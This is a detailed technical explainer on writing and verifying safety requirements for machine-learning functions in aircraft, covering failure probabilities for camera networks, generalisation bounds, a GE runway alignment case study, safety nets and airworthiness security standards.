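The tolerable error rate has risen by a factor of about 400 million because errors in successive images were assumed to be independent. That assumption is false for a camera, because successive images are so alike that a model that misreads one will probably misread the next. If 90 per cent of errors are followed by another error, the probability that a run of errors reaches ten is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. The overall error rate then has to be below about 7 in a billion.

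### Where the probability comes from

A frozen model does not fail at random as a valve does, so Pai derives the probability from the inputs:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) P(x)

The sum covers every possible input x. P(x) is the probability of meeting that input in operation, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. If a model misreads every snow-covered runway and no others, and 2 per cent of an airline's landings are on snow, its failure probability there is 2 per cent. At an airline that flies only in the tropics, the same model has a failure probability of zero. The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the operation, and it means little unless the ODD states how often each condition occurs.

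### The emergency braking example

Pai applies this idea to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had described the system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). A network looks for the sign in each image from a forward-facing camera. Conventional software confirms the sign if the network finds it in enough of 12 successive images, and a controller then alerts the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert. Pilots are still responsible for spotting the signs, so a faulty alert is a minor failure, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

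The aircraft's movement limits how many images the system can use. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. If the system has to start detecting the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection.

Pai assumes that the camera works, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, that processing adds nothing misleading to them, and that nothing else in view resembles the sign. The derivation then has four steps.

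1. Allocate the objective. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the failures that can lead to a hazard, gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴.
2. Define the failure. If the software needs at least 6 detections to confirm a sign, the constituent fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images.
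3. Calculate the tolerable miss rate. If the network misses a sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up for i from 7 to 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124.
4. Add a margin. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which lowers the probability of failure to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

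The main requirements, slightly reworded, are:

- The average probability of failing to detect a No Entry sign shall be less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
- The software shall confirm a sign whenever at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection.
- The network shall miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of test images.
- The network's generalisation error, meaning its true error rate on new images, shall be at most 12.4 per cent.

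The 10 per cent error rate follows arithmetically from the safety objective, although it sounds alarming for an aircraft system. The same method can also show when a requirement is too weak. Dmitriev and colleagues used a less exact formula and accepted a miss rate of 19 per cent while requiring 5 detections. Under Pai's formula, the probability of missing a sign with those values is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

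Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The omission affects the choice of threshold. If the software needed only 5 detections, the network would be allowed to miss the sign in about 17 per cent of images, but the crew would get more warnings about signs that do not exist.

### When the errors cluster

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence when writing the requirements. Random errors are a middle case between perfect behaviour and a network that is consistently wrong, and testers will check the finished constituent against real image sequences, where errors can cluster.

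The defence works for the requirement about whole signs but not for the one about single images. Suppose 1 sign in 100 is badly faded, and the network misses faded signs in 60 per cent of images and all other signs in 5 per cent. Its overall miss rate is under 6 per cent, within the limit of 10. But even if errors on different images of the same sign are independent, the system fails to confirm two-thirds of the faded signs. These make up about 0.7 per cent of all signs, more than 30 times the objective.

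Another of Pai's requirements could reveal such a problem. It limits misses to 18.7 per cent of any set of 12 images, in effect two images. Most faded signs would break this limit, but it is too strict as a pass mark for every sign. Even if a network's errors were independent and occurred at the permitted rate of 10 per cent, about one sign in nine would break the limit, although the confirmation software can tolerate six misses.

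Testers therefore have to count missed signs as well as missed images. By the rule of three, demonstrating a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter takes 15,000 independent encounters with no missed sign, or 7,500 average flights. A test crew could taxi past signs more often than an average flight does, but repeated runs past the same few signs would not be independent.

### Limits set by severity class

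*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, uses a more direct method for models that output a number. It measures the exceedance rate, which is the share of samples whose error is larger than a safety threshold. An average can hide a dangerous error. If 99 bearings are exact and one is wrong by 50 degrees, the average error is only half a degree. The threshold must come from a regulation, from the tolerance of an equivalent conventional system, or from engineering judgement agreed with the authority.

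Dalla Corte proposes these limits on the exceedance rate:

| Severity class | All test data | Weakest conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% | 15% |
| Major | 5% | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% | 1.5% |

The lower two rows are written for future rules, because EASA does not yet accept machine learning for such functions. For the right-hand column, engineers divide the data into groups, such as night with poor visibility, and apply the limit to the groups with the highest exceedance rates or the least coverage. If a group fails, they must exclude those conditions from the ODD or return to development. A similar check would have caught the faded signs if someone had made them a separate group.

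The percentages do not follow from the safety objectives. From minor to catastrophic, the limit becomes 10 times stricter, while the allowed probability falls by a factor of a million. At 10 outputs a second, a model for a major function could exceed its threshold 1,800 times an hour, and the rest of the system would have to stop all but one in 180 million of those errors from causing the failure. Dalla Corte calls the limits ambitious but achievable, and relies on monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to cover the remaining risk. The limits may be useful targets for a supplier who does not yet know the final system, but the applicant still needs a calculation like Pai's.

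### The FAA's six characteristics

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects applicants to write requirements for each, then show that the deployed system meets them. The sample requirements below are for the traffic camera, and their figures are invented. "Modelling data" means the data used to build the model.

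| Characteristic | Meaning | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | On the modelling data, the bearing shall be wrong by more than 1 degree in at most 3 per cent of images. |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its ODD | Inside the ODD, the function shall report a bearing for each aircraft. Outside it, the function shall mark its output as invalid within 0.5 seconds. |
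| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | On new flight recordings, the bearing shall be wrong by more than 1 degree in at most 5 per cent of images. |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Tests shall establish the 5 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence, treating encounters, not images, as independent. |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input is disturbed | A change in brightness of up to 10 per cent shall move the bearing by at most 0.2 degrees. |
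| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers all valid inputs | The modelling data shall include every combination of distance, direction, light, visibility and background in the ODD. |

The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" for a model's output outside the ODD, but a model can also do things inside its ODD that no requirement calls for. The term "level of confidence" could refer to the test result, as in the sample, or to a score that accompanies each output. An applicant should agree with the agency on which meaning applies before choosing a figure.

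The list reflects the FAA's preference for judging the finished product rather than the process that produced it. In the talk *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, FAA specialist Pham (2025) argues that an item's requirements come from the system level, and that neither they nor their verification should depend on how the developer chooses to build the item. Data completeness fits this principle badly because a conventional program has no training data. But Pham considers it important for a model's reliability, so even an approach centred on the product has to look at how developers made it.

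None of the six gives a probability per flight hour. An applicant could set the expected error with a calculation like Pai's, but would also need a requirement on how errors cluster.

### Generalisation bounds

A model may be wrong on 3 per cent of the images used to build it and 5 per cent of new ones. This difference is called the generalisation gap. Under Objective LM-04 in EASA's Concept Paper, applicants should provide quantifiable limits on the gap, known as generalisation bounds. A bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate differs from the measured one by no more than ε".

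The simplest bound uses test data. A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For the braking system, Pai takes δ = 0.001 and sets ε at 0.012, half the difference between the miss rates of 0.124 and 0.1. With these values, the inequality requires 26,393 images. Pai calls this figure pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors. The normal approximation, which Pai suggests as an alternative, would require about 6,800 images.

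Dalla Corte subtracts ε from the limit for the whole test set and uses a stricter δ of 0.0001. With Hoeffding's inequality, 50,000 samples give an ε of about 1 percentage point, so a model for a major function would have to score 4 per cent or lower to meet the 5 per cent limit. With 2,000 samples, ε is almost 5 points and even a perfect model would barely pass. Dalla Corte applies no such margin to the weakest conditions. In the thesis's worked example, one of these conditions has 96 images, for which ε would be about 23 points. Engineers can use the limits for weak conditions to decide what to investigate, but they cannot guarantee performance from samples this small.

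Theoretical bounds start from the training data instead. They are much harder to make useful, because training has already picked the weights that suit that data. The simplest kind has to allow for every model that training could have produced. If there are M of them,

ε = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 100,000 training images, ε is more than 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound does not rule out any error rate. Reducing ε to 1 percentage point would take about 110 billion images. The shorter formula is valid only for data that played no part in choosing the model, although Pai suggests using it to size the training set as well.

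Tighter theoretical bounds exist. Some depend on a norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, because networks with smaller weights should generalise better. But the MLEAP Consortium, which reviewed these methods for EASA, warns that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so an engineer who used one to choose between two networks could choose the worse one. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet the objective with a mixture of theory and extensive testing, but at present testing has to provide most of the evidence.

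### For and against a failure probability

The strongest reason to give a trained model a failure probability is that its requirement already permits some errors, and system designers need to know how many to expect before they can decide how much checking to put around the model. Pai's definition would also work for conventional software. For example, the anti-skid formula that divides by zero fails whenever the aircraft is stationary, and engineers could calculate how often that happens. They have no reason to, because they can remove the fault, whereas a trained model's errors often cannot be removed.

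Safety engineers still have reason to be cautious. Established practice under ARP4761A includes only hardware failures in fault trees. Pai replies that the mathematics works for any probability and that the tree is used here to set requirements, not to verify them. This reply is fair but incomplete, because fault trees often multiply probabilities. If two networks each miss 1 per cent of signs, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss the same sign. If they learned from the same pictures and struggle with the same faded signs, the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

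The probability can also change while the software stays the same. Pai notes that it remains constant only as long as the inputs keep the same distribution. If an airline opens a route to a snowy airport, a model's failure rate could rise immediately. In a conventional program, a new route may expose existing errors but does not add any.

Small probabilities are also difficult to measure. One aircraft that flew continuously for a year without a hazardous error would support a claimed error rate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is low enough for a minor failure but more than 30 times too high for a major one. A fleet or a realistic simulator could gather evidence faster, but not fast enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For the most severe failures, the applicant needs something other than sampling, such as an exhaustive comparison with a table or a conventional system that limits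 the effects of the model's errors. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends combining hazard analysis with requirements on performance and data, and refers to conventionally developed monitors that limit what the whole system can do.

A failure probability is therefore most defensible for less severe failures, for events that testers can count, and as an addition to the DAL. For the traffic camera, the engineers could keep the limit on wrong bearings per image and add a requirement about whole encounters (again with invented figures):

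> In at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters, the ML constituent shall report a correct bearing in at least 6 of the first 12 images after the other aircraft comes within 2 kilometres.

Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. At ten encounters an hour and $2,000 an hour for the two aircraft, the test would last 300 hours and cost $600,000.

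## Deriving safety requirements from hazards: a runway alignment example

Engineers have to limit how often a function may be wrong and decide what the rest of the aircraft must do when it is wrong. They derive these requirements from the hazard assessment by tracing each dangerous event to the component that could cause it.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) derives safety requirements from hazards for a hypothetical camera system that keeps an aircraft in line with the runway after touchdown. Engineers at GE did the research with FAA sponsorship, but it is not FAA policy. They assumed design assurance level A because their previous example, a battery monitor, was only at level D.

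### Three cameras and one simulated runway

Such a system could help land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images unlike the training data. The network uses each remaining image to calculate the aircraft's lateral position (its distance to the side of the centre line) and its heading angle relative to the centre line. The flight management system determines a correction from the results of all three subsystems and sends commands to the autopilot. A pilot can override the autopilot in one version of the design, while the other version has no human supervision.

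Paul and colleagues used a public dataset from Stanford University and existing networks trained on it. The images come from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna Caravan moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport while a camera on its right wing took one image a second. There are 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. Software shrinks each image to 8 by 16 pixels, which keeps the network small enough for a verification tool to analyse.

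The table shows each network's loss on the test images, a figure that combines the mean squared errors of the two outputs.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all four conditions. It does better at night than the network trained only on night images, but its loss is still four to six times higher at night than by day.

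The loss is hard to relate to safety. If it adds squared metres to squared degrees, as it appears to, a loss of 15.7 could mean a typical error of 4 metres in position, 4 degrees in angle, or some mixture. An error of 4 metres might put a wheel on the grass, while an error of 4 degrees would affect the steering differently. The test images also come from the same simulated runway and camera position as the training images, so they provide no evidence about other runways, real cameras, or the views from the nose and the left wing.

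### From the aircraft down to the network

The function can fail in two ways covered by the hazard assessment. It can stop producing an output, or it can produce a wrong one without anybody noticing. Paul and colleagues trace both failures down through three levels.

| Level | Loss of output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| Runway perception subsystems | No correction data from any of the three | Hazardously misleading correction from the three combined |
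| Network | The filter rejects unfamiliar images, so the network produces no output | Noise, tilt or distortion missing from the training data leads to wrong values |

All six failure conditions are classed as catastrophic during landing, and the list is not exhaustive. In the left-hand column, a recalibrated camera might produce images that differ slightly from the training data. The filter would reject them, and if this happened in all three subsystems, the flight management system would have no position to steer by. In the right-hand column, a tilted image might pass the filter and cause the network to output a wrong position, which the autopilot would then follow.

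The network can also be wrong about an ordinary image because that image was not in its training data. Paul and colleagues call this "acceptable" behaviour, since no network is expected to be right every time, but they still classify it as a failure condition if it can contribute to one at a higher level. This definition suits learned functions because it depends on the consequences of an output rather than on whether a developer made a mistake.

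They then give four requirements, slightly reworded here:

- System requirement: during approach and landing, the runway perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the centre lines of the aircraft and the runway.
- High-level requirement: the network shall compute this angle during the same phases when it receives a filtered image.
- Low-level requirement: the training data shall include augmented images that exercise all known, non-adversarial variations in the input that can affect the model's output under the foreseeable operating conditions.
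- Downstream requirement: the flight management system shall announce that it cannot determine the lateral position when the corrections from all three subsystems disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

The high-level requirement follows from the system requirement in the usual way, but the low-level requirement is a derived requirement. Paul and colleagues could not trace requirements to particular parts of the network, so they started from the harm the network could cause and wrote a requirement on its training data to reduce that harm. This requirement does not cover deliberate attacks, which need separate requirements.

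### The Overarching Properties

The applicant also needs an argument that connects the requirements to the evidence, because a list of requirements does not show that a system is safe. Paul and colleagues base their argument on the Overarching Properties, which came out of an FAA initiative. A product must have all three properties to gain approval. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe them as a new way to express the established principles that engineers should specify a product properly and that the product should do what they specified and nothing harmful beyond that.

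| Property | Meaning | What the GE argument requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need, including safety and regulations | The requirements cover every need and engineers can verify them. The development data suits the operating conditions and contains no malicious or incorrect samples |
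| Correctness | The product matches that description under foreseeable operating conditions | The network meets its requirements, both after training and once installed, when tested on separate data that represents the operating conditions |
| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable impact | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the network component, and a requirement mitigates each one |

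Engineers can show Innocuity for conventional code by checking that any lines without a requirement are harmless, but they cannot pick out the equivalent weights in a network. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, the report on the battery monitor, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) therefore argue by contradiction. If engineers have listed and mitigated every way the component could cause harm, no part of it can have an unacceptable impact.

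The argument is valid only if the list is complete. In the runway report, Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. Correctness is also hard to prove. In the battery report, they concede that it may be impossible to guarantee that the test data represents the operating conditions when those conditions vary continuously, as light and position do.

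The runway example uses the Overarching Properties only for the network and its input filter. The developers of the cameras, flight management system and autopilot can follow DO-178C and the other conventional standards. GE's argument also relies on the assumption that the cameras' software prepares images in flight exactly as it prepared the training and test images. If it doesn't, the test results may no longer apply.

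*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the Overarching Properties too abstract to be a complete means of compliance unless engineers refine them first. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the properties apply to technologies that have no agreed detailed objectives. They cite 14 case studies, including GE's battery monitor. The battery study did not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data was, but Daw and Holloway report that it did establish Innocuity. That is surprising, since the 2023 version of GE's argument for Innocuity relies on the component meeting its requirements.

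*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) compares arguments for three machine-learning applications and finds that they have some elements in common but use different strategies for each technology. An applicant who uses the Overarching Properties therefore has to justify the objectives as well as meet them, and the authority has to judge a new argument each time. Neither has to do this under DO-178C, which lists the objectives in advance.

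### Errors that the network cannot detect

In the battery report, requirements on the network component alone had to mitigate all of its failure conditions, but the runway example showed that component requirements alone were not enough.

Suppose the aircraft had only the right-hand camera, and the network estimated that the aircraft was on the centre line when it was 5 metres to the left. The image would be ordinary, so the filter would accept it. The network would have no information except the image and what it learned in training, and its wrong answer would look like a right one. Better training data could make such errors rarer, but no requirement on this component could ensure that it detects the rest.

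Another component has to detect these errors, using information that the network does not have. Paul and colleagues therefore used three subsystems and wrote the downstream requirement for the flight management system, which can compare the subsystems' outputs. They also changed the argument for Innocuity so that a requirement on a downstream component counts as mitigation.

The safety argument for the network now depends on work that another team or company may do. To show Innocuity, the network's developer need only show that suitable downstream requirements exist. The developer of the flight management system verifies them separately under the conventional process. If that team later changed the comparison, for example to reduce false alarms, it could invalidate the network's safety argument even though the network had not changed. The two teams therefore need to trace the requirement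 in both directions.

### Missing position, tolerance and probability

Paul and colleagues present the requirements to illustrate a method and do not claim to have shown that the system has the three properties. Testing the requirements as a reviewer would is still useful, because real projects could easily repeat the same omissions.

The system requirement covers only the heading angle. No requirement covers the lateral position, even though the network outputs it and the system is meant to keep the aircraft on the centre line. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centre line but 15 metres to one side has a heading angle of zero. A subsystem that reported this angle correctly and gave no position would meet the requirement while the aircraft ran along the edge of the runway.

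The requirement also sets no tolerance, time limit or probability, so a subsystem that was 20 degrees out would arguably still "compute the angle". The same team wrote a more precise requirement for the battery monitor, which must signal that the battery needs maintenance when the battery's state of health falls below 70 per cent, with a tolerance of 1 per cent either way.

The stated phases of flight do not match the data either. The requirement applies during approach and landing, and the report defines the approach as beginning long before touchdown, but the training images show the view from an aircraft on the runway. Either the requirement should cover only the roll after touchdown, or the developers need images taken from the air.

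These gaps affect the argument for Intent, which requires a complete description of the behaviour. They also make Correctness too easy to show, because almost any network can meet a requirement that specifies no tolerance. Daw and Holloway recommend writing the required robustness and generalisation into the requirements, as part of Intent. The methods for demonstrating these properties then belong to Correctness, and the argument for Innocuity covers inputs beyond those tested.

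### "All known" variations

The low-level requirement on the training data is hard to verify. A reviewer can check whether the data contains tilted images, but not whether it contains "all known" variations, because the requirement does not list them or specify whose knowledge counts. A team that knew of few variations could meet it more easily than a team that had studied the subject. Even a single variation, such as tilt, can take infinitely many values, and the requirement does not specify how many the data must include or in what combinations.

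It also concerns only what goes into training. A network can train on thousands of tilted images and still misjudge the next one. Paul and colleagues call an analysis of this requirement's quality important but out of scope. An improved version, with invented figures, could have one part for the data and one for the behaviour:

> For each variation listed in the ODD, the training data shall include at least 1,000 images in each tenth of the permitted range. When the same variations are applied to separate test images, the reported position shall change by at most 0.5 metres and the angle by at most 0.3 degrees.

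The list could still be incomplete, but reviewers could now read it and point out what was missing.

### When the outputs agree and are wrong

The downstream requirement applies only when all three outputs disagree. It does not specify how far apart two outputs must be to count as disagreeing. If "disagree" means that no two outputs match, the alarm misses several dangerous cases.

| Outputs | Does the alarm sound? |
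|---|---|
| One wrong, two right | No, but a majority vote would give the right answer |
| Two wrong in the same way, one right | No, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer |
| All three wrong in the same way | No |
| All three different for 10 cycles | Yes |
| All three different, but two match by chance in every tenth cycle | No, because the count keeps restarting |

None of the four requirements specifies a majority vote, so even the harmless case in the first row depends on an unwritten decision about the flight management system.

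The three networks are likely to share errors if they were trained on similar images. The chosen network does worst at night, when it is dark for all three cameras. Suppose each subsystem gives a seriously wrong output in a fraction p of landings, and the flight management system follows the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two subsystems are wrong together in about 3p² of landings. This stays below one in a billion if p is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. If one error in ten affected all three subsystems at once, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁸, a limit 1,800 times stricter.

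Daw and Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes evaluating common modes, causes that could make several parts fail together. Paul and colleagues leave verifying the system's failure conditions to later safety assessments, which would need to examine common modes. Using networks of different designs, as one published level C system does, could reduce the number of shared errors, but the same faded centre line could still mislead three different networks.

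The delay before the alarm also matters, but it depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the requirement does not specify. An aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second with its nose 2 degrees off the runway direction drifts sideways by 1.4 metres every second. Before the alarm sounded, it would drift 1.4 metres at ten cycles a second and 14 metres at one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator took its images.

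After the alarm, a pilot or another system has to take over steering. In the version without human supervision, an alarm alone would only replace incorrect steering with no steering, and the hazard assessment classes both as catastrophic.

### When the filter rejects every image

The left-hand column of the hazard table concerns loss of output. None of the four requirements deals with it:

- The system requirement calls for an angle throughout approach and landing, but does not say what should happen if there is none.
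- The high-level requirement applies only when the network receives a filtered image, so it does not apply when the filter rejects the image.
- The low-level requirement might lead to fewer rejections, because a network trained on more varied images could use a more permissive filter. It does not limit the number of rejections.
- The downstream requirement depends on a disagreement between three outputs, and missing outputs cannot disagree.

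Fog or a low sun could therefore cause all three filters to reject their images, and the aircraft would lose its steering without violating the high-level requirement or triggering the alarm. In GE's terms, the argument for Innocuity fails here because the safety assessment identifies a failure condition that no requirement mitigates.

The filter has no requirement either. Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to define an abnormal input precisely enough to design a filter for complex data such as images. In many systems, engineers can make the filter strict because rejecting a doubtful input is safe. For example, a collision-warning camera that switches itself off leaves the pilot no worse off than before it was installed. An aircraft rolling down a runway at speed, however, needs constant steering. A stricter filter would prevent some wrong outputs but cause more losses of output,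 so engineers have to limit how often each occurs.

### A fuller set of requirements

The following requirements would close most of these gaps. All figures are invented, and a real project would derive them from the safety objective and the runway width.

> While the aircraft is on the runway and moving faster than 10 metres per second, under any conditions in the ODD, each subsystem shall output its lateral position and heading angle, or mark its output as invalid, within 0.1 seconds of each image.

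> In at least 99 per cent of test images, the output shall be valid, with the position within 1 metre and the angle within 0.5 degrees of the values recorded by precise instruments.

> The flight management system shall steer by a backup source, and alert any crew, when either of these conditions has lasted 0.3 seconds: no two valid outputs agree to within 2 metres and 1 degree, or the agreed position differs from the satellite position by more than 5 metres.

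The limit of 99 per cent covers rejected images as well as wrong outputs, so developers cannot meet it by making the filter stricter. The comparison with satellite navigation can catch errors that all three cameras share, because darkness and faded paint do not affect satellite signals. The aircraft still needs cameras because steering along the centre line takes an accuracy of a metre or so, whereas a check only has to detect an error large enough to take the aircraft off the runway. The backup source must work without the cameras, and it needs its own requirements and safety assessment.

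The existing network would probably fail the accuracy requirement. If every output were wrong by 1 metre and 0.5 degrees, the loss would be 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The network's loss is at least 2.7 even by day, so it must either exceed the limits in more than 1 per cent of images or make a few errors of more than 8 metres or 8 degrees.

### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues limit errors in another way, by storing a correction for every input their collision-avoidance networks get wrong. They call the networks and corrections together a safety net. The table shows the results for the best networks. One MiB is about a million bytes, and the numbers of corrections were calculated from the other published figures.

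| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

On a workstation, the software took less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce each piece of advice, and the aircraft needs only one a second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the vertical corrections more efficiently would reduce the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB.

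A safety net has advantages over GE's three cameras. It supplies the right answer, whereas comparing the cameras only raises an alarm. It needs no second sensor, and shared errors are not a problem, because the software checks each input against a list of known mistakes. A poor network makes the table of corrections longer but does not make the system less safe. Christensen and colleagues also argue that the exhaustive comparison meets several EASA objectives at once, including the one on generalisation bounds, because no error remains at any point in the original table.

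In flight, however, most inputs fall between those points. The software rounds each one to the nearest point and uses that point's advice. The points for the other aircraft's direction are 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft 4 degrees to the right would normally get the advice for one straight ahead. At the longest ranges, the points are 8,000 feet apart. The original system, which the safety net replaces, interpolates between neighbouring points, so the two can give different advice even though they match at every point. An earlier safety net by other researchers was checked over whole regions instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and one moment of the encounter.

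Engineers cannot apply the method to the runway cameras, because no table can list every possible image with the aircraft's position, even at 8 by 16 pixels. They could store the test images that the network got wrong, but a camera would almost never produce exactly the same image again.

A safety net also depends on other components when an input lies outside its table, for example when the other aircraft is too far away. A simple range check can detect such an input, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar image. Christensen and colleagues leave the response to the surrounding system, so its engineers still have to write a requirement for that response.

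## Requirements that protect the function from attack

The safety requirements for the runway cameras are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to steer the aircraft off the runway. Paul and colleagues state this assumption in their requirement on training data, which calls for "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations". A developer could include thousands of tilted, noisy and badly lit images, meet the requirement in full, and still have no evidence of how the function handles an image that somebody has deliberately altered.

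Leaving out attacks is reasonable because aviation has a separate process for them. It creates a gap only if nobody writes the requirements that cover attacks, and none of the four requirements in the runway example does. GE's argument for Intent also depends on the development data containing no malicious samples, but no requirement specifies how to keep them out.

### Averages and worst cases

An error rate is an average over the conditions an aircraft is likely to meet, as EASA reminds applicants who are estimating a model's errors in operation. A pixel pattern that would mislead the network but almost never occurs in nature therefore adds almost nothing to a failure probability like Pai's. But an attacker who can produce that pattern decides when it occurs, however rare it is in nature.

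An attacker can move the runway network's output much further than random noise of the same size. The network's images have 128 pixels, and for very small changes the output moves roughly in proportion to the change in each pixel. Suppose that changing any pixel's brightness by 1 per cent moves the reported position by 5 centimetres, to the left for some pixels and to the right for others. If random noise brightens or darkens every pixel by 1 per cent, most of the effects cancel out, and the position typically moves by √128 × 5, or about 57 centimetres. An attacker who chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel can make all the effects add up, which moves the position by 128 × 5 centimetres, or 6.4 metres.

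Random noise has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of producing the attacker's pattern, so a tester who adds noise to images will almost certainly never see it. The attacker's advantage grows with image size. The pattern does about 11 times as much damage as typical noise in an image of 128 pixels, and 1,000 times as much in an image of a million pixels.

Deleting "non-adversarial" from the requirement would not be enough, because a list of known attacks goes out of date when somebody invents a new one. EASA notes that no protective measure for machine learning has proved effective in all cases, and warns that a learned function's protection may weaken faster than conventional equipment's.

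### From threat to requirement

Airworthiness security deals with what regulators call intentional unauthorized electronic interaction. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule, defines this as human action that could affect the aircraft by accessing its information or interfaces without authorization, or by misusing, disrupting or altering them. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks and jamming. The attack must also be able to affect safety, so stealing passengers' credit-card details from a cabin device is outside the scope unless the device could also give access to a system that matters to safety.

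DO-326A sets out the security process and DO-356A the methods. Their European equivalents are ED-202A and ED-203A. For the traffic camera, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Define the scope. Engineers list the parts they need to protect, the connections between them and the people allowed to use them. The list includes the model file and the port where mechanics plug in a laptop to load software.
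2. Identify the threat conditions, which are the harmful effects an attack could have. Many match failure conditions in the functional hazard assessment, such as a wrong bearing on the pilot's display, and have the same severity.
3. Assess the risk. Engineers trace each route an attacker could take and judge how difficult it would be.
4. Choose security measures, such as a digital signature on the model file. Each gets a security assurance level, which works like a DAL. Level 3 is for protection against the more severe threats.
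5. Write requirements for the measures and show that they work, using analysis, reviews and tests that imitate an attacker. If the remaining risk is still too high, engineers repeat the process.

According to the training company Sassofia's *Cyber Security Initial Airworthiness Role and Purpose of AMC 20-42*, whether a risk is acceptable depends on its severity, the difficulty of the attack and the type of aircraft. A threat with major effects may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a helicopter.

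Unlike valve failures, attacks have no known frequency, so engineers judge how difficult an attack would be instead. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, so there is no record from which to estimate a rate. Attacks are also not independent of each other in the way that failures of worn valves are, because someone who finds a weakness in one aircraft can use it against the whole fleet on the same day.

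### The rules in force

Since 2020, a general European rule, CS 25.1319, has required applicants to protect new designs of large aeroplanes against electronic attack. EASA has similar provisions for small aeroplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers. According to *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024), suppliers of systems and equipment must also identify, assess and mitigate the risks.

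EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts ED-202A and its companion standards as a means of compliance. EUROCAE has since replaced ED-202A with ED-202B, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), which improves the guidance on analysing the effects of changes. EASA's *Regulations & Standards* page still lists the older edition, so an applicant who wants to use ED-202B should agree this with the agency. ED-203A remains current, although EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* page lists a draft change to it. Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, announced a further document in July that answers industry's questions about applying both standards.

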